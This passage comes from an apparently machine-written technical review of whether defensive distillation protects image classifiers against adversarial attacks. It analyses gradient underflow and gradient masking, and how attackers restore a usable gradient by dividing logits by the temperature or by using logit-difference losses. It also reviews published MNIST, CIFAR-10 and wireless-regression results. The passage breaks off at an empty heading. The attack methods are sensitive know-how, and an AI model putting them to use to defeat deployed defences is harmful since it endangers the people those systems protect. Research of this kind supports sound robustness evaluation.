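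How often the distortion matters depends on how the logits move together. In Katzir and Elovici's two-class network, one logit was close to minus the other, so a pixel that raised B also lowered A. Losing the term for A then halves the gradient but leaves every sign correct. In ten-class networks, the signs may not be correct. Some evidence from training suggests that the lost term does harm by itself. *Grokking or Glitching?* reports an experiment in which keeping every logit within 100 of the largest prevented underflow, but the sudden jumps in training loss that the paper investigates persisted.

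Underflow during the backward pass can also leave some pixels with a zero gradient but not others, in which case FGSM perturbs only part of the image. An error of $10^{-35}$ is only about three orders of magnitude above the point where 32-bit numbers begin to lose digits, and the backward pass still has to multiply it by the derivatives of every layer.

Iterative FGSM fares no better from a zero gradient, however many steps it takes. Its first step is

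$$x'_1 = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x + \alpha\, \text{sign}(0)\} = x$$

The second step begins at the same image, computes the same zero gradient and also goes nowhere.

Iterative FGSM can still move the image when the gradient is distorted. If the early steps happen to reduce the margin, the errors grow exponentially. Below a margin of 16.6 the missing term returns, and the attack can then proceed as it would on an ordinary network. But the early steps can also increase the margin until the gradient is zero, and the image then stops moving.

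### Dividing the logits by the temperature

Carlini and Wagner's correction is simple. The attacker computes the gradient from

$$F'(x) = \text{softmax}\big(z(x)/T\big)$$

where $T$ is the temperature used in training. In the example, 500, 100 and 0 become 5, 1 and 0 again, and the errors return to −0.0244, 0.0179 and 0.0066. The new factor $1/100$ cancels the hundredfold logit gradients, so the attacker recovers the ordinary network's input gradient, which for the three pixels is −0.055, 0.060 and 0.031.

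The attacker makes this change only in their own calculation, and then submits the resulting image to the real network at $T = 1$.

The recovered gradient gives the attacker a useful direction, though not always the one that exact arithmetic would have produced at $T = 1$. At $T = 1$, class B outweighs class C by a factor of about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$, so the exact gradient points almost entirely towards B. After division, B outweighs C by less than three to one, so the gradient component for a pixel that lowers B slightly but raises C strongly can change sign.

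The attacker also doesn't need to know the training temperature. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) divide the logits by the gap between the two largest and then multiply them by a constant $t$, which works on any network with oversized logits. If $t$ is too large, the softmax saturates, and if it is too small, the whole gradient shrinks towards the rounding error. With two classes, the gradient is proportional to $t/(1 + e^t)$, which is largest when $t$ is about 1.28. They report that attacks with a carefully chosen $t$ were stronger than attacks with the plain cross-entropy loss on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

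*Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) describes three situations in which a failed gradient attack on any defence is not evidence of robustness. One is a loss of zero. The paper also recommends using a temperature above 1 in the attacker's loss.

Oversized logits do not fully explain why attacks fail on distilled networks, however. Carlini and Wagner report that the original JSMA also fails, even though it works directly on the logits, where nothing saturates. They point out that JSMA treats all logits as equally important. If changing a pixel would raise the target's logit by 10 but also raise the least likely class's logit by 15, JSMA rejects the pixel, even though the unlikely class would still have almost no probability. They argue that larger logits magnify this flaw.

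But JSMA ranks pixels by the product of two sums of logit derivatives, and otherwise checks only the signs of the sums. Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies every product by 10,000 and leaves the ranking unchanged. If distillation only rescaled the logits, JSMA would choose the same pixels as before and succeed just as often. Its failure against the distilled network suggests that distillation also changes the logits relative to one another.

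The FGSM results raise the same difficulty. Carlini and Wagner, citing Papernot and McDaniel, write that distillation remained effective against FGSM even after the logits were divided by $T$, and that they cannot explain why. If distillation only rescaled the logits, dividing by $T$ would restore an ordinary network, and FGSM should work on it as usual.

### Correctly and wrongly classified inputs

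Saturation shrinks the errors only if the network's predicted class matches the label in the attacker's loss. In Katzir and Elovici's analysis, as the logits grow, the probability of the correct class on a correctly classified image approaches 1, so its error approaches $1 - 1 = 0$. On a misclassified image, the same probability approaches 0, so the error approaches $0 - 1 = -1$, its largest possible magnitude.

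A targeted attack uses the attacker's chosen class as the label, so the network's prediction differs from the label from the start. With logits 500, 100 and 0 for classes A, B and C, and B as the target, the errors are 1, −1 and 0. Rounding does not meaningfully change any of them, and the gradient is the difference between the logit gradients of A and B. Plain targeted FGSM therefore gets a clean direction even when untargeted FGSM gets no gradient from the same network.

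Katzir and Elovici tested this on their two-digit network, distilled at $T = 30$. Untargeted FGSM left most images correctly classified, and untargeted iterative FGSM and JSMA failed similarly. Targeted FGSM, targeted iterative FGSM, and Carlini and Wagner's attack changed the network's answers. Katzir and Elovici had expected no difference between targeted and untargeted attacks, because with two classes the only wrong answer is the target.

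The formula shows how informative this comparison is. If A is correct and B is the only other class, the two versions of FGSM take the signs of

$$q_B\, \nabla_x(z_B - z_A) \quad \text{(untargeted)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad q_A\, \nabla_x(z_B - z_A) \quad \text{(targeted)}$$

Both factors are positive, so in exact arithmetic the two attacks produce the same image. The only difference is that $q_A$ is almost 1 and $q_B$ is almost 0. So when the targeted attack fooled the network and untargeted FGSM did not, the cause was limited numerical precision, not the network's smoothness.

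This is hard to reconcile with Carlini and Wagner, who write FGSM in its targeted form and still report gradients that are almost always zero. The way the software computes the loss may explain the discrepancy. The errors above are correct for a program that computes the loss directly from the logits. A program that computes the softmax first must take the logarithm of a target probability that has already rounded to zero, and may return no usable derivative.

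Katzir and Elovici also trained a single network without a teacher, using hard labels and a high temperature, and ran it at $T = 1$. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it was about as accurate and as resistant to adversarial examples as a fully distilled network. This is evidence against the idea that the soft labels provide the protection. It fits an explanation based on large logits, since training at a high temperature produces them with or without a teacher.

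Their broader conclusions go too far. Their claimed proof that distillation can protect completely against untargeted attacks covers only the gradient at $T = 1$, and an attacker can recover the untargeted gradient by dividing the logits by $T$. They also conclude that no defence can block targeted attacks without destroying the network's ability to learn, since both rely on the same gradient. This assumes that a defence must suppress the gradient, but a defence could instead move the decision boundaries farther from natural images and leave the gradient intact.

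### Zero gradients without distillation

If oversized logits cause the zero gradients, they should do so in any network, distilled or not. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) found such a case by accident when they trained ordinary classifiers, with no defence, to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot paper. The task has two classes and is very easy, and the networks often gave the correct class a probability of exactly 1.

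Mahmood and colleagues attacked 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles with projected gradient descent (PGD), which is iterative FGSM from a random starting point near the image. On a 20-layer network trained only on clearly filled or clearly empty bubbles, the gradient was zero at every pixel for all 1,000 images on the first step. On a smaller convolutional network, it was zero for all 500 filled bubbles and none of the empty ones. A linear classifier produced no zero gradients. They warn that random starting points do not reliably fix the problem, because the gradient can be zero at the new point too.

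They traced the zeros to the softmax by working through two similar marks by hand. One, with logits of 18.5 and −18.1, had a nonzero gradient, while the other, with logits of 49.2 and −48.6, had a gradient of zero. The second mark's logit gap of 97.8 makes the smaller probability about $3 \times 10^{-43}$, which 32-bit arithmetic can just represent if it keeps the reduced-precision numbers below $10^{-38}$. Since the result was zero, the software had probably replaced those numbers with zero.

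The corrected attack replaced cross-entropy with the difference between the two logits, which involves no exponentials and so cannot saturate. The table gives the percentage of the 1,000 bubbles that the 20-layer network still classified correctly after a stronger version of PGD, run once with each loss. The harder training set included artificial marks close to the borderline between filled and empty.

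| Perturbation limit | Easy training set, cross-entropy | Easy training set, logit difference | Harder training set, cross-entropy | Harder training set, logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100% | 100% | 30.4% | 0% |
| 16/255 | 100% | 99.5% | 64.7% | 0% |
| 64/255 | 100% | 50.0% | 64.5% | 0% |
| 255/255 | 100% | 0% | 64.4% | 0% |

With a perturbation limit of 255/255, the attacker can turn any image into any other, so no classifier can be robust. Yet the cross-entropy attack still found no adversarial examples for the network trained on the easy set. On the harder set, the same attack also did worse when the limit rose from 8/255 to 16/255, although a larger limit only adds to the perturbations the attacker can choose from. Both results are signs of gradient masking, which arose here without a teacher or a raised temperature.

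On the easy set at 16/255, even the attack that avoided the softmax fooled the network on only 5 of the 1,000 images. A network can therefore have a zero gradient and still be hard to fool with small perturbations, so a zero gradient alone doesn't prove the critics of distillation right.

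## How FGSM and iterative FGSM fare against distilled networks

FGSM can fail on a distilled network in two ways. It may push the image in the right direction without reaching a decision boundary, or it may have no usable gradient and hardly push the image at all. Both failures lower the success rate, so the rate alone can't identify which one occurred. Most published tests report little besides success rates, but some of the numbers are detailed enough to suggest why the attack failed.

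### FGSM on handwritten digits

Papernot and McDaniel tested FGSM, with $\epsilon = 0.3$ and 10,000 images, on the nine-layer MNIST classifier from the JSMA experiments and on versions of it distilled at temperatures from 1 to 100. The attack's success rate fell from 88.03% without distillation to below 1.5% at $T = 100$.

That last figure is close to the error rate on clean images. The undistilled network misclassified 0.49% of the clean test images, and a network with the same architecture that Carlini and Wagner distilled at $T = 100$ misclassified 0.9%. Papernot and McDaniel do not mention excluding misclassified images. If they counted these as successful attacks, most of the remaining successes may be ordinary classification errors.

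Gradient underflow would produce this result, but so would decision boundaries that had moved too far from the images for FGSM to cross. Papernot and McDaniel could have distinguished between these explanations by counting how many of the 10,000 images FGSM changed at all. They did not publish that count or the size of the gradients, and they did not adapt the attack to the defence.

Sen, Sen and Chatterjee (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Classification Models*, ran a similar test seven years later. They attacked several large photograph classifiers with FGSM but tried the defence only on MNIST, using a small network with two convolutional layers and a distillation temperature of 100. Their results give the accuracy under attack at nine perturbation limits:

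| $\epsilon$ | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.98% | 92.91% |
| 0.007 | 96.50% | 92.75% |
| 0.01 | 96.25% | 92.65% |
| 0.02 | 95.85% | 92.75% |
| 0.03 | 95.25% | 92.46% |
| 0.05 | 93.66% | 92.16% |
| 0.1 | 85.56% | 92.11% |
| 0.2 | 54.05% | 91.31% |
| 0.3 | 27.27% | 91.11% |

The distilled network's last accuracy figure, at $\epsilon = 0.3$, is uncertain. Sen and colleagues list 9,291 correct images out of 10,000 but an accuracy of 0.9111, and they use 92.91% in their text. The lower figure, 91.11%, is more plausible because 9,291 is also the count for unaltered images and accuracy had already fallen to 91.31% at $\epsilon = 0.2$. The ordinary network's last entry has a similar but smaller discrepancy of 0.4 percentage points.

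Distillation lowered the clean-image accuracy of Sen and colleagues' network by four percentage points, whereas Papernot and colleagues lost less than 1.28 points on MNIST at any temperature. As a result, under attack, the ordinary network was still more accurate than the distilled one for every $\epsilon$ up to 0.05. The larger loss may be due to the training schedule, because the logits need time to grow to their larger size and Sen and colleagues trained for only ten passes through the data at a low learning rate.

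At larger perturbations, the defence looks very strong. Raising $\epsilon$ from 0 to 0.2 lowers the ordinary network's accuracy by 43 points and the distilled network's by 1.6. If the gradient had been zero for every image, the distilled network's accuracy would not have changed, so FGSM must have altered some of the images. This result is consistent with the wide spread of logit sizes that Carlini and Wagner measured, which would leave some images with a usable gradient, but also with a network that resists most perturbations.

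Sen and colleagues favour the second reading and attribute the result to smoother decision boundaries, but they did not measure the boundaries or correct the attack for masking. They acknowledge that distillation is less robust to Carlini and Wagner's attack, which they left for future work. Their experiment therefore supports Papernot and McDaniel's finding that plain FGSM fails, but adds no evidence about why.

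### The weakness of FGSM itself

The targeted form of FGSM, which rarely worked on Inception v3, is also weak against smaller undefended networks. Carlini and Wagner ran targeted attacks on undistilled networks with Papernot and colleagues' architecture, using 1,000 test images from each dataset. For each image they tried three target classes: the easiest wrong class to reach, a random wrong class, and the hardest wrong class to reach.

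| Target class | FGSM, MNIST | FGSM, CIFAR-10 | Iterative FGSM, both datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Random | 42% | 51% | 100% |
| Hardest | 0% | 1% | 100% |

Carlini and Wagner searched for any $\epsilon$ that worked, so a tight perturbation limit cannot explain these failures. FGSM fails because it chooses its direction once, at the original image. A larger $\epsilon$ only moves the image farther along the same line, apart from pixels that reach the end of their range. If the target class doesn't get the highest score anywhere on that line, no $\epsilon$ will work. Iterative FGSM recomputes its direction at each step, and it needed smaller changes. With random targets on MNIST, its average $\epsilon$ was 0.19, compared with 0.26 for FGSM, even though FGSM's average includes only the attempts that worked.

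This weakness doesn't explain Papernot and McDaniel's result. They made one adversarial image from each test image and had a success rate of 88.03% on the undistilled network, which suggests an untargeted attack, and FGSM works well for those. The fall at $T = 100$ needs another explanation. But a defender who stops FGSM has only stopped an attacker who computes the gradient once and doesn't update it as the image changes.

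### FGSM after dividing the logits

Carlini and Wagner report, without explanation, that FGSM still fails after the attacker divides the logits by $T$. It is hard to know how much weight to give this result, because they state no success rate, dataset or perturbation limit for it. They cite a report by Papernot and McDaniel, but that report describes no test with divided logits. Perhaps one of the two teams ran the experiment without writing it up.

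If the result is correct, distillation must have done more than rescale the logits. If it had only rescaled them, the success rate on Papernot and McDaniel's test would have returned to about 88% after the division.

Inexact scaling is probably not the reason. The logits in Carlini and Wagner's distilled network were about 83 times larger than usual, so dividing by 100 makes them slightly too small. For example, logits that should be 5, 1 and 0 for classes A, B and C become 4.15, 0.83 and 0. Class B then outweighs class C in the gradient by a factor of 2.3 instead of 2.7, which would rarely reverse the gradient's sign for a pixel.

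The form of the attack could matter more. Carlini and Wagner define FGSM as a targeted attack, and with random targets it failed in 58% of attempts on their ordinary MNIST network. If dividing the logits had restored a success rate of, say, 30%, the defence might still have seemed effective, even though most of the failures would have come from FGSM's own weakness. This remains a guess without the actual success rate.

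Another possibility is that the divided gradient is correct at the original image but changes quickly nearby, so that one long step overshoots. The modified JSMA gives this idea some support. It also divides the logits by $T$, but it recomputes the gradient after every pixel it changes. At $T = 100$ it reached its target class on 96.4% of MNIST images, compared with 86% on an undistilled network. An attacker can therefore use the divided gradient to fool a distilled network by repeatedly updating it.

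However, JSMA makes large changes to a few pixels, and a network could be sensitive to those while resisting small changes to all of them. Carlini and Wagner do not report an iterative FGSM attack with divided logits, which would resolve the question. If that attack succeeded where FGSM failed, the single step would be the cause of FGSM's failure. If both failed, distillation would have provided some real robustness to small changes across all pixels.

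### Label smoothing

Like distillation, label smoothing softens the labels, but it uses fixed values, such as the 0.9 that Papernot and colleagues gave the correct class. It needs no teacher and doesn't necessarily raise the temperature. Papernot and colleagues report that David Warde-Farley and Ian Goodfellow tested it after reading an early draft of the distillation paper and found that it made networks partially resistant to FGSM.

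JSMA still succeeded 86% of the time when Papernot and colleagues smoothed the labels themselves, so they suggest that label smoothing may be enough to stop a simple attack that needs little computation, but not a more powerful iterative one. This reading is reasonable, but the two teams tested different attacks with different perturbations, so the number of steps may not explain the difference.

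It is unlikely that underflow caused the resistance to FGSM. With ten classes, Papernot and colleagues' labels had 0.01 for each wrong class. At $T = 1$, the loss is lowest when the correct class's logit exceeds each of the other nine by

$$\ln\frac{0.9}{0.01} = \ln 90 \approx 4.5$$

A logit gap of 4.5 gives the correct class a probability of about 0.91, so the loss gradient at its logit is about −0.09. This value does not round to zero, so an FGSM attacker still has a normal gradient. If Warde-Farley and Goodfellow used similar labels at an ordinary temperature, their result means that softened labels can hinder FGSM even when nothing rounds to zero.

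The same effect might explain why FGSM still fails on a distilled network after the attacker has divided the logits. The distilled and label-smoothed networks were both trained on soft labels, and the attacker can compute the gradient of either, but a single step along it works poorly. If so, Papernot and colleagues were right that the labels matter as well as the temperature. This would not show that the distilled network is secure, since JSMA fooled the label-smoothed network almost as often as an ordinary one.

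This explanation has a difficulty too. The teacher trains on hard labels at a high temperature, and its logits can grow to compensate, so its probabilities on the training images may be almost as extreme as those of an ordinary network at $T = 1$. The softness of the labels depends on how far the teacher's training has gone, whereas label smoothing fixes it in advance.

### Iterative FGSM on images

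Iterative FGSM is a better test of distillation than FGSM because it almost never fails on an undefended network. With steps of 1/256 of the pixel range, Carlini and Wagner's version reached even the hardest target class at an average $\epsilon$ of 0.26 on MNIST and 0.023 on CIFAR-10.

Carlini and Wagner then distilled both networks at $T = 100$ and report that all the earlier attacks failed. Their table for the distilled networks covers only their own three attacks, which succeeded every time, so it gives no separate result for iterative FGSM. They explain why FGSM, JSMA and two other attacks fail, but do not discuss iterative FGSM, which a zero gradient would also stop.

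On the undistilled networks, Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful however much it changed the image. If they applied the same rule to the distilled networks, the fall from 100% success to zero cannot be due to robustness. An attacker who may change every pixel by the full range can turn a 7 into an ordinary 1, and a distilled network with 99% accuracy will almost certainly classify that image as a 1. Adversarial images in this loose sense always exist, so an attack that finds none has missed them.

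Targeted iterative FGSM worked on Katzir and Elovici's two-digit classifier, so the attack does not fail on every distilled network. Their network had fewer classes than those on which the attack failed, and distillation had enlarged its logits much less. The software may also have computed the loss differently.

### Wireless networks and regression

The same five researchers tested the defence on wireless communication in two studies. *Defensive Distillation based Adversarial Attacks Mitigation Method for Channel Estimation* (Catak, Kuzlu and colleagues, 2022) uses a neural network to estimate how a radio signal changes between transmitter and receiver. The receiver compares known "pilot" symbols with what arrives. *The Adversarial Security Mitigations of mmWave Beamforming Prediction Models using Defensive Distillation* (Kuzlu, Catak and colleagues, 2022) uses a neural network to predict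 how a base station with many antennas should aim its beam at a user. Both studies include FGSM and iterative FGSM, the latter under the name BIM.

Both networks perform regression rather than classification. The researchers measure the mean squared error between the networks' numerical estimates and the correct values. An attacker tries to increase this error, since there is no class to change.

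It isn't obvious what defensive distillation means for a regression network. Removing the division by $T$ after training doesn't change which class a classifier chooses, but it does change a regression network's estimates. If training divided the outputs by 100 and deployment did not, every estimate would be a hundred times too large. Soft labels also lose their purpose, because a regression teacher supplies a single number, just as the original label does. Papernot and colleagues had warned that extending the method beyond classification is "not trivial", since it requires a substitute for the probability vectors.

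Catak and colleagues describe a softmax with a temperature, but the network layers they list end in a convolution with an ordinary activation function. A softmax would not suit the task, because its outputs are always positive and sum to 1, while the real and imaginary parts of a radio channel can be negative. Their teacher is also larger than the distilled network, with 23,533 parameters to 6,977. Their method looks more like Hinton and colleagues' compression than defensive distillation.

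Without a softmax, the critics' explanation does not carry over either. For $n$ outputs $f_k$ with correct values $y_k$, the loss gradient is

$$\nabla_x J = \frac{2}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} (f_k - y_k)\,\nabla_x f_k$$

The gradient here has no exponentials that can saturate. It can be zero if every estimate is exactly right, if the outputs have stopped responding to the input, or if its terms cancel. A high training temperature does not by itself cause any of these.

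Catak and colleagues nevertheless found a large effect. On clean inputs, the ordinary and distilled networks both had an error of about 0.028. Under attack, the errors were as follows:

| $\epsilon$ | Ordinary, FGSM | Ordinary, iterative FGSM | Distilled, FGSM | Distilled, iterative FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0285 | 0.0285 | 0.0279 | 0.0282 |
| 0.5 | 0.0347 | 0.0368 | 0.0279 | 0.0292 |
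| 1.0 | 0.0530 | 0.0730 | 0.0281 | 0.0292 |
| 2.0 | 0.1212 | 0.1920 | 0.0289 | 0.0292 |
| 3.0 | 0.2345 | 0.3065 | 0.0301 | 0.0292 |

They summarise these results with an "attack success ratio", which at $\epsilon = 3.0$ falls from 0.904 to 0.066 for iterative FGSM and from 0.690 to 0.096 for FGSM. They describe the ratio as the share of samples that the attacker can make the network mispredict, but their formula computes something else:

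$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i} \frac{E_i^{\text{adv}} - E_i}{E_i^{\text{adv}}}$$

Here $E_i$ is the error on clean input $i$, $E_i^{\text{adv}}$ is the error on its attacked version, and $m$ is the number of inputs. A value of 0.904 means that the attack caused, on average, about 90% of the error on an attacked input, not that it succeeded on 90% of the inputs. The mean error rose elevenfold.

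The last column of the table is suspicious. Against the distilled network, iterative FGSM does no more damage at $\epsilon = 3.0$ than at 0.5, although the larger limit allows far larger changes. At 3.0 it does less damage than FGSM, whereas on the ordinary network it does more at every limit from 0.5 upwards. Every input that FGSM can produce also lies within the iterative attack's limit, so the iterative attack failed to find more damaging inputs that it could have used.

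The size of $\epsilon$ also suggests that the attack was weak. In the sample of data that Catak and colleagues print, no value is much larger than 0.9 in absolute value. If the rest of the data are similar, an attacker who can change every value by up to 3.0 can replace any input with any other. No useful estimator could withstand that, because it would have to give the right answer for one signal while receiving another. An increase in error of only about 5% therefore shows that the attack fell far short of what this $\epsilon$ allows.

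The cause might be a spoiled gradient or the settings of the attack. Iterative FGSM can move an input no farther than its step size times its number of steps. If that product was small when Catak and colleagues attacked the distilled network, raising $\epsilon$ would have made no difference. But the attack on the ordinary network kept getting stronger up to $\epsilon = 3.0$, so this explanation would require the settings to differ between the two tests. Catak and colleagues do not state the step size or the number of steps.

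Carlini and Wagner's attack raised the error of the undefended network only from 0.0283 to 0.0298, far less than iterative FGSM did at the larger limits. Because it had so little effect there, it provides little evidence about a defended network.

Kuzlu and colleagues tested beam prediction in three simulated places, one outdoors and two indoors, with $\epsilon$ between 0.03 and 0.10. In an indoor setting with a 2.5 GHz signal, the errors, in thousandths, were:

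| $\epsilon$ | Ordinary, FGSM | Ordinary, iterative FGSM | Distilled, FGSM | Distilled, iterative FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.60 | 1.11 | 2.58 | 2.58 |
| 0.05 | 1.31 | 2.66 | 2.54 | 2.55 |
| 0.08 | 2.29 | 5.15 | 2.55 | 2.59 |
| 0.10 | 2.82 | 6.79 | 2.58 | 2.65 |

The distilled network's error is high to begin with and hardly changes with the attack or its strength. Under FGSM, its error is more than four times the ordinary network's at $\epsilon = 0.03$ and is lower than the ordinary network's only at $\epsilon = 0.10$. A network that had learned so little that it gave almost the same answer for every input would produce similar figures. It would be truly robust, but only because its answers barely depended on the input.

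Adversarial training, which also trains the network on attacked inputs with correct labels, did better here than distillation against FGSM. Its error at $\epsilon = 0.10$ was 1.43 thousandths, a little over half that of the distilled network. Against iterative FGSM, its error was lower than the distilled network's at $\epsilon = 0.08$ (2.40 thousandths versus 2.59) but higher at 0.10 (3.32 versus 2.65). Kuzlu and colleagues conclude that distillation is the more resilient defence against stronger attacks, which in this setting rests on the fact that the distilled network's error changes little as $\epsilon$ grows.

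The other two settings provide better evidence of a real effect. With iterative FGSM at $\epsilon = 0.10$, distillation reduced the error from 11.9 to 5.6 thousandths outdoors and from 5.1 to 3.8 thousandths in the second indoor setting. Outdoors, the distilled network's error still rose from 2.0 to 5.6 thousandths as $\epsilon$ went from 0.03 to 0.10, so its gradient remained usable for the attack. The reduction in error may be real partial protection, or the distilled network's gradient may be less informative than the ordinary network's. If the protection is real, it probably comes from training a small network on a larger one's estimates, since a regression network has no temperature to lower at deployment.

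Neither study corrects for gradient masking. Kuzlu and colleagues write that distillation lowers the gradients to zero, which makes the standard objective impractical for an attacker, and they present this as how the defence works. Carlini and Wagner had described the same effect as the reason not to trust the defence. An easy first check would have been to compare iterative FGSM with random noise of the same size. If the noise had raised a distilled network's error more than the attack did, that would have shown that the attack was not working properly.

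## Whether adversarial examples are any farther away

The dispute over defensive distillation is about whether it increases the distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example. Papernot and colleagues defined robustness as this distance, averaged over images. If training has made the network less sensitive, an attacker has to alter an image more to change its class. But if it has only made the gradient less useful to the attacker, the distance is unchanged, and a better attack will find the nearest adversarial example.

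Gradient size does not determine the distance. Close to an image a network is roughly linear, so the smallest $\epsilon$ that turns class A into class B is about

$$\epsilon^* \approx \frac{z_A - z_B}{\sum_j \left|\partial (z_A - z_B)/\partial x_j\right|}$$

In the earlier example, an ordinary network has logits 5, 1 and 0, so the gap between A and B is 4. The three pixels change that gap at rates of 2, −3 and −1. An attacker who moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the right direction closes the gap by $6\epsilon$, so the class changes at $\epsilon = 4/6$, or about 0.67. If every logit is 100 times as large, the gap is 400, the attacker closes it by $600\epsilon$, and the class still changes at the same $\epsilon$.

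A successful attack gives only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and Carlini and Wagner point out that this bound is useful only if the attack is strong. A strong attack on a distilled network has to avoid the cross-entropy gradient at $T = 1$. Researchers have done this by rescaling or bypassing the softmax, taking the gradient from another network, or using no gradient at all.

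### Attacks with a usable gradient

In their 2016 note, Carlini and Wagner repaired JSMA by dividing the logits by $T$ and changing how the attack ranks pixels. The original attack multiplies a pixel pair's effect on the target class by its effect on all the other classes. The repaired version subtracts one effect from the other and considers a single pixel at a time. It succeeded 96.4% of the time on an MNIST network distilled at $T = 100$, changing an average of 36.4 pixels, or 4.7% of the image. They report that it also worked at other temperatures between 1 and 100.

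The same attack succeeded 86% of the time against an ordinary network and changed 45 pixels. Taken literally, these figures mean that distillation brought adversarial examples closer. Carlini and Wagner call the comparison "not an entirely fair" one because they had modified the attack to work on distilled networks. It may be fairer to match each network with the version of JSMA that suits it. The original JSMA changed about 32 pixels on an ordinary digit classifier, so the distilled network needed about 15% more, although the two classifiers also differed in other ways.

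Both versions of JSMA are greedy. They commit to one pixel or pair at a time and never take a change back, so they can easily miss a smaller perturbation. For their longer paper, Carlini and Wagner built attacks that search for the smallest perturbation directly. The basic one looks for a change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

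The first term is the squared $L_2$ distance, the sum of the squared pixel changes. The function $f$ measures how far the target class $t$ trails the highest-scoring other class. With $\kappa = 0$, it falls to zero when the target catches up, and the attacker then has no reason to push further. The constant $c$ sets how strongly the attack favours reaching the target class over keeping the change small. For each image, the attack tries 20 values of $c$ by binary search and runs up to 10,000 optimisation steps for each value.

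Because $f$ uses logits, the softmax cannot flatten it. This matters even without distillation. Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of $f$ on an ordinary MNIST network. The attack reached random target classes every time when they measured the target's deficit in logits, but only 44% of the time when they measured it in probabilities. With probabilities, it reached the hardest targets only 18% of the time.

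The scale of the logits also doesn't affect the attack's best perturbation. If distillation only multiplied every logit by 100, $f$ would be 100 times as large, and dividing $c$ by 100 would cancel this. Any difference in distance between an ordinary and a distilled network must therefore have another cause. Distillation may have changed the network in some other way, two training runs may have differed by chance, or the search may have worked less well on one of the networks.

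Carlini and Wagner adapted the attack to two other measures of distance. To change as few pixels as possible, they run the basic attack, freeze the pixel whose change contributes least, and repeat until the attack fails. To keep the largest single change small, which is the distance that FGSM's $\epsilon$ limits, they penalise every change above a threshold and keep lowering the threshold. All three attacks succeeded on every image, for networks distilled at $T = 100$ as well as for ordinary ones. The average distances for random target classes, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, were:

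| Distance | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pixels changed | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| $L_2$ distance | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Largest change to any component ($L_\infty$) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

On MNIST, distillation increased the distances by 12% to 25%. Papernot and colleagues had reported far larger gains, 790% on MNIST and 556% on CIFAR-10, by counting the features that JSMA altered. With an attack that searches for the fewest pixels, the increases are 19% and 15%. The two CIFAR-10 figures count slightly different things, since JSMA's count treats a pixel's three colour values separately, but that cannot explain such a large gap. Most of the reported gain came from JSMA's poor performance on distilled networks.

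These distances also help explain why FGSM failed. Papernot and McDaniel gave FGSM a limit of $\epsilon = 0.3$, and it succeeded less than 1.5% of the time on an MNIST network distilled at $T = 100$. On a network with the same architecture and temperature, Carlini and Wagner found adversarial examples at an average $L_\infty$ distance of 0.14 for the easiest wrong class. If half of their images had needed a distance of 0.3 or more, the average would have been at least 0.15, so more than half had an adversarial example within FGSM's limit. Unless the two training runs produced very different networks, FGSM failed on nearly all of the images that had an adversarial example within that limit.

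### The increase on CIFAR-10

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation provides "only marginal value" and that their $L_\infty$ attack does about equally well with and without it. This summarizes the MNIST results reasonably well, but on CIFAR-10 distillation raised the average $L_2$ distance for random targets by 82% and the average $L_\infty$ distance by 77%. For the hardest target class, the $L_2$ distance rose from 0.51 to 0.92 and the $L_\infty$ distance from 0.019 to 0.038.

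For the easiest target class, the $L_2$ distance more than doubled, from 0.17 to 0.36, but the printed $L_\infty$ distance fell from 0.0092 to 0.002. The 0.002 is probably a misprint, because it is less than a tenth of the average for random targets on the same network, while every other easiest-class figure for the distilled networks is at least about half the corresponding average.

Whether an increase of about 80% is marginal depends on the starting distance. Here the distance rose from 0.013, or about 3 brightness levels out of 255, to 0.023, or about 6. Kurakin and colleagues ran iterative FGSM with a limit of 8 levels, which would be enough to make the distilled network assign a typical image to a random target class. "Marginal" is therefore fair for someone deciding whether to rely on the defence, since the attack still succeeds on every image and a person would probably not notice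 the change. It is too dismissive as a description of the measurements, because pure gradient masking would leave the distances unchanged, and two of the three on CIFAR-10 changed considerably.

Overfitting is one possible explanation. Carlini and Wagner's ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 98% of its training images correctly but only 80% of other images, and its cross-entropy loss was 0.05 on the training images and 1.2 on the others. Papernot and colleagues had expected soft labels to prevent overfitting, and this network had far more room for improvement than an MNIST classifier with 99.5% accuracy. If overfitting is the reason, part of their argument holds, but for a much smaller effect than they claimed. However, the comparison involves only one ordinary and one distilled network, so chance differences in training could also have contributed.

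### Distance and temperature

Papernot and colleagues based their case on the finding that JSMA succeeded far less often against networks distilled at high temperatures. If the attack failed because adversarial examples were farther away, the distance to them should also grow with the temperature.

Carlini and Wagner tested this by training MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA's success rate fell rapidly as the temperature rose, as in the original experiments. They then used their $L_2$ attack with random targets to measure the average distance to an adversarial example on each network. The correlation between temperature and distance was −0.05, so a linear trend would account for about 0.25% of the variation.

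A correlation coefficient can understate a relationship that is not a straight line. JSMA's success rate on MNIST had mostly levelled off by $T = 20$, and the distance to the adversarial examples might have done the same. But a distance that rose early and then stayed level would still give a positive coefficient, and the reported one is slightly negative. For MNIST, this coefficient is the clearest evidence that a higher temperature defeats the attack without moving the adversarial examples farther away.

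It also suggests that temperature did not cause the 25% increase in $L_2$ distance on MNIST. The second round of training could have caused it at any temperature, or the two networks could have differed by chance. Carlini and Wagner report the test only for MNIST. It would be more informative on CIFAR-10, where the increase is larger. If the distance there grew with temperature, that would support Papernot and colleagues. If it stayed the same, that would point to the second round of training or to chance.

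### Attacks through an undistilled substitute

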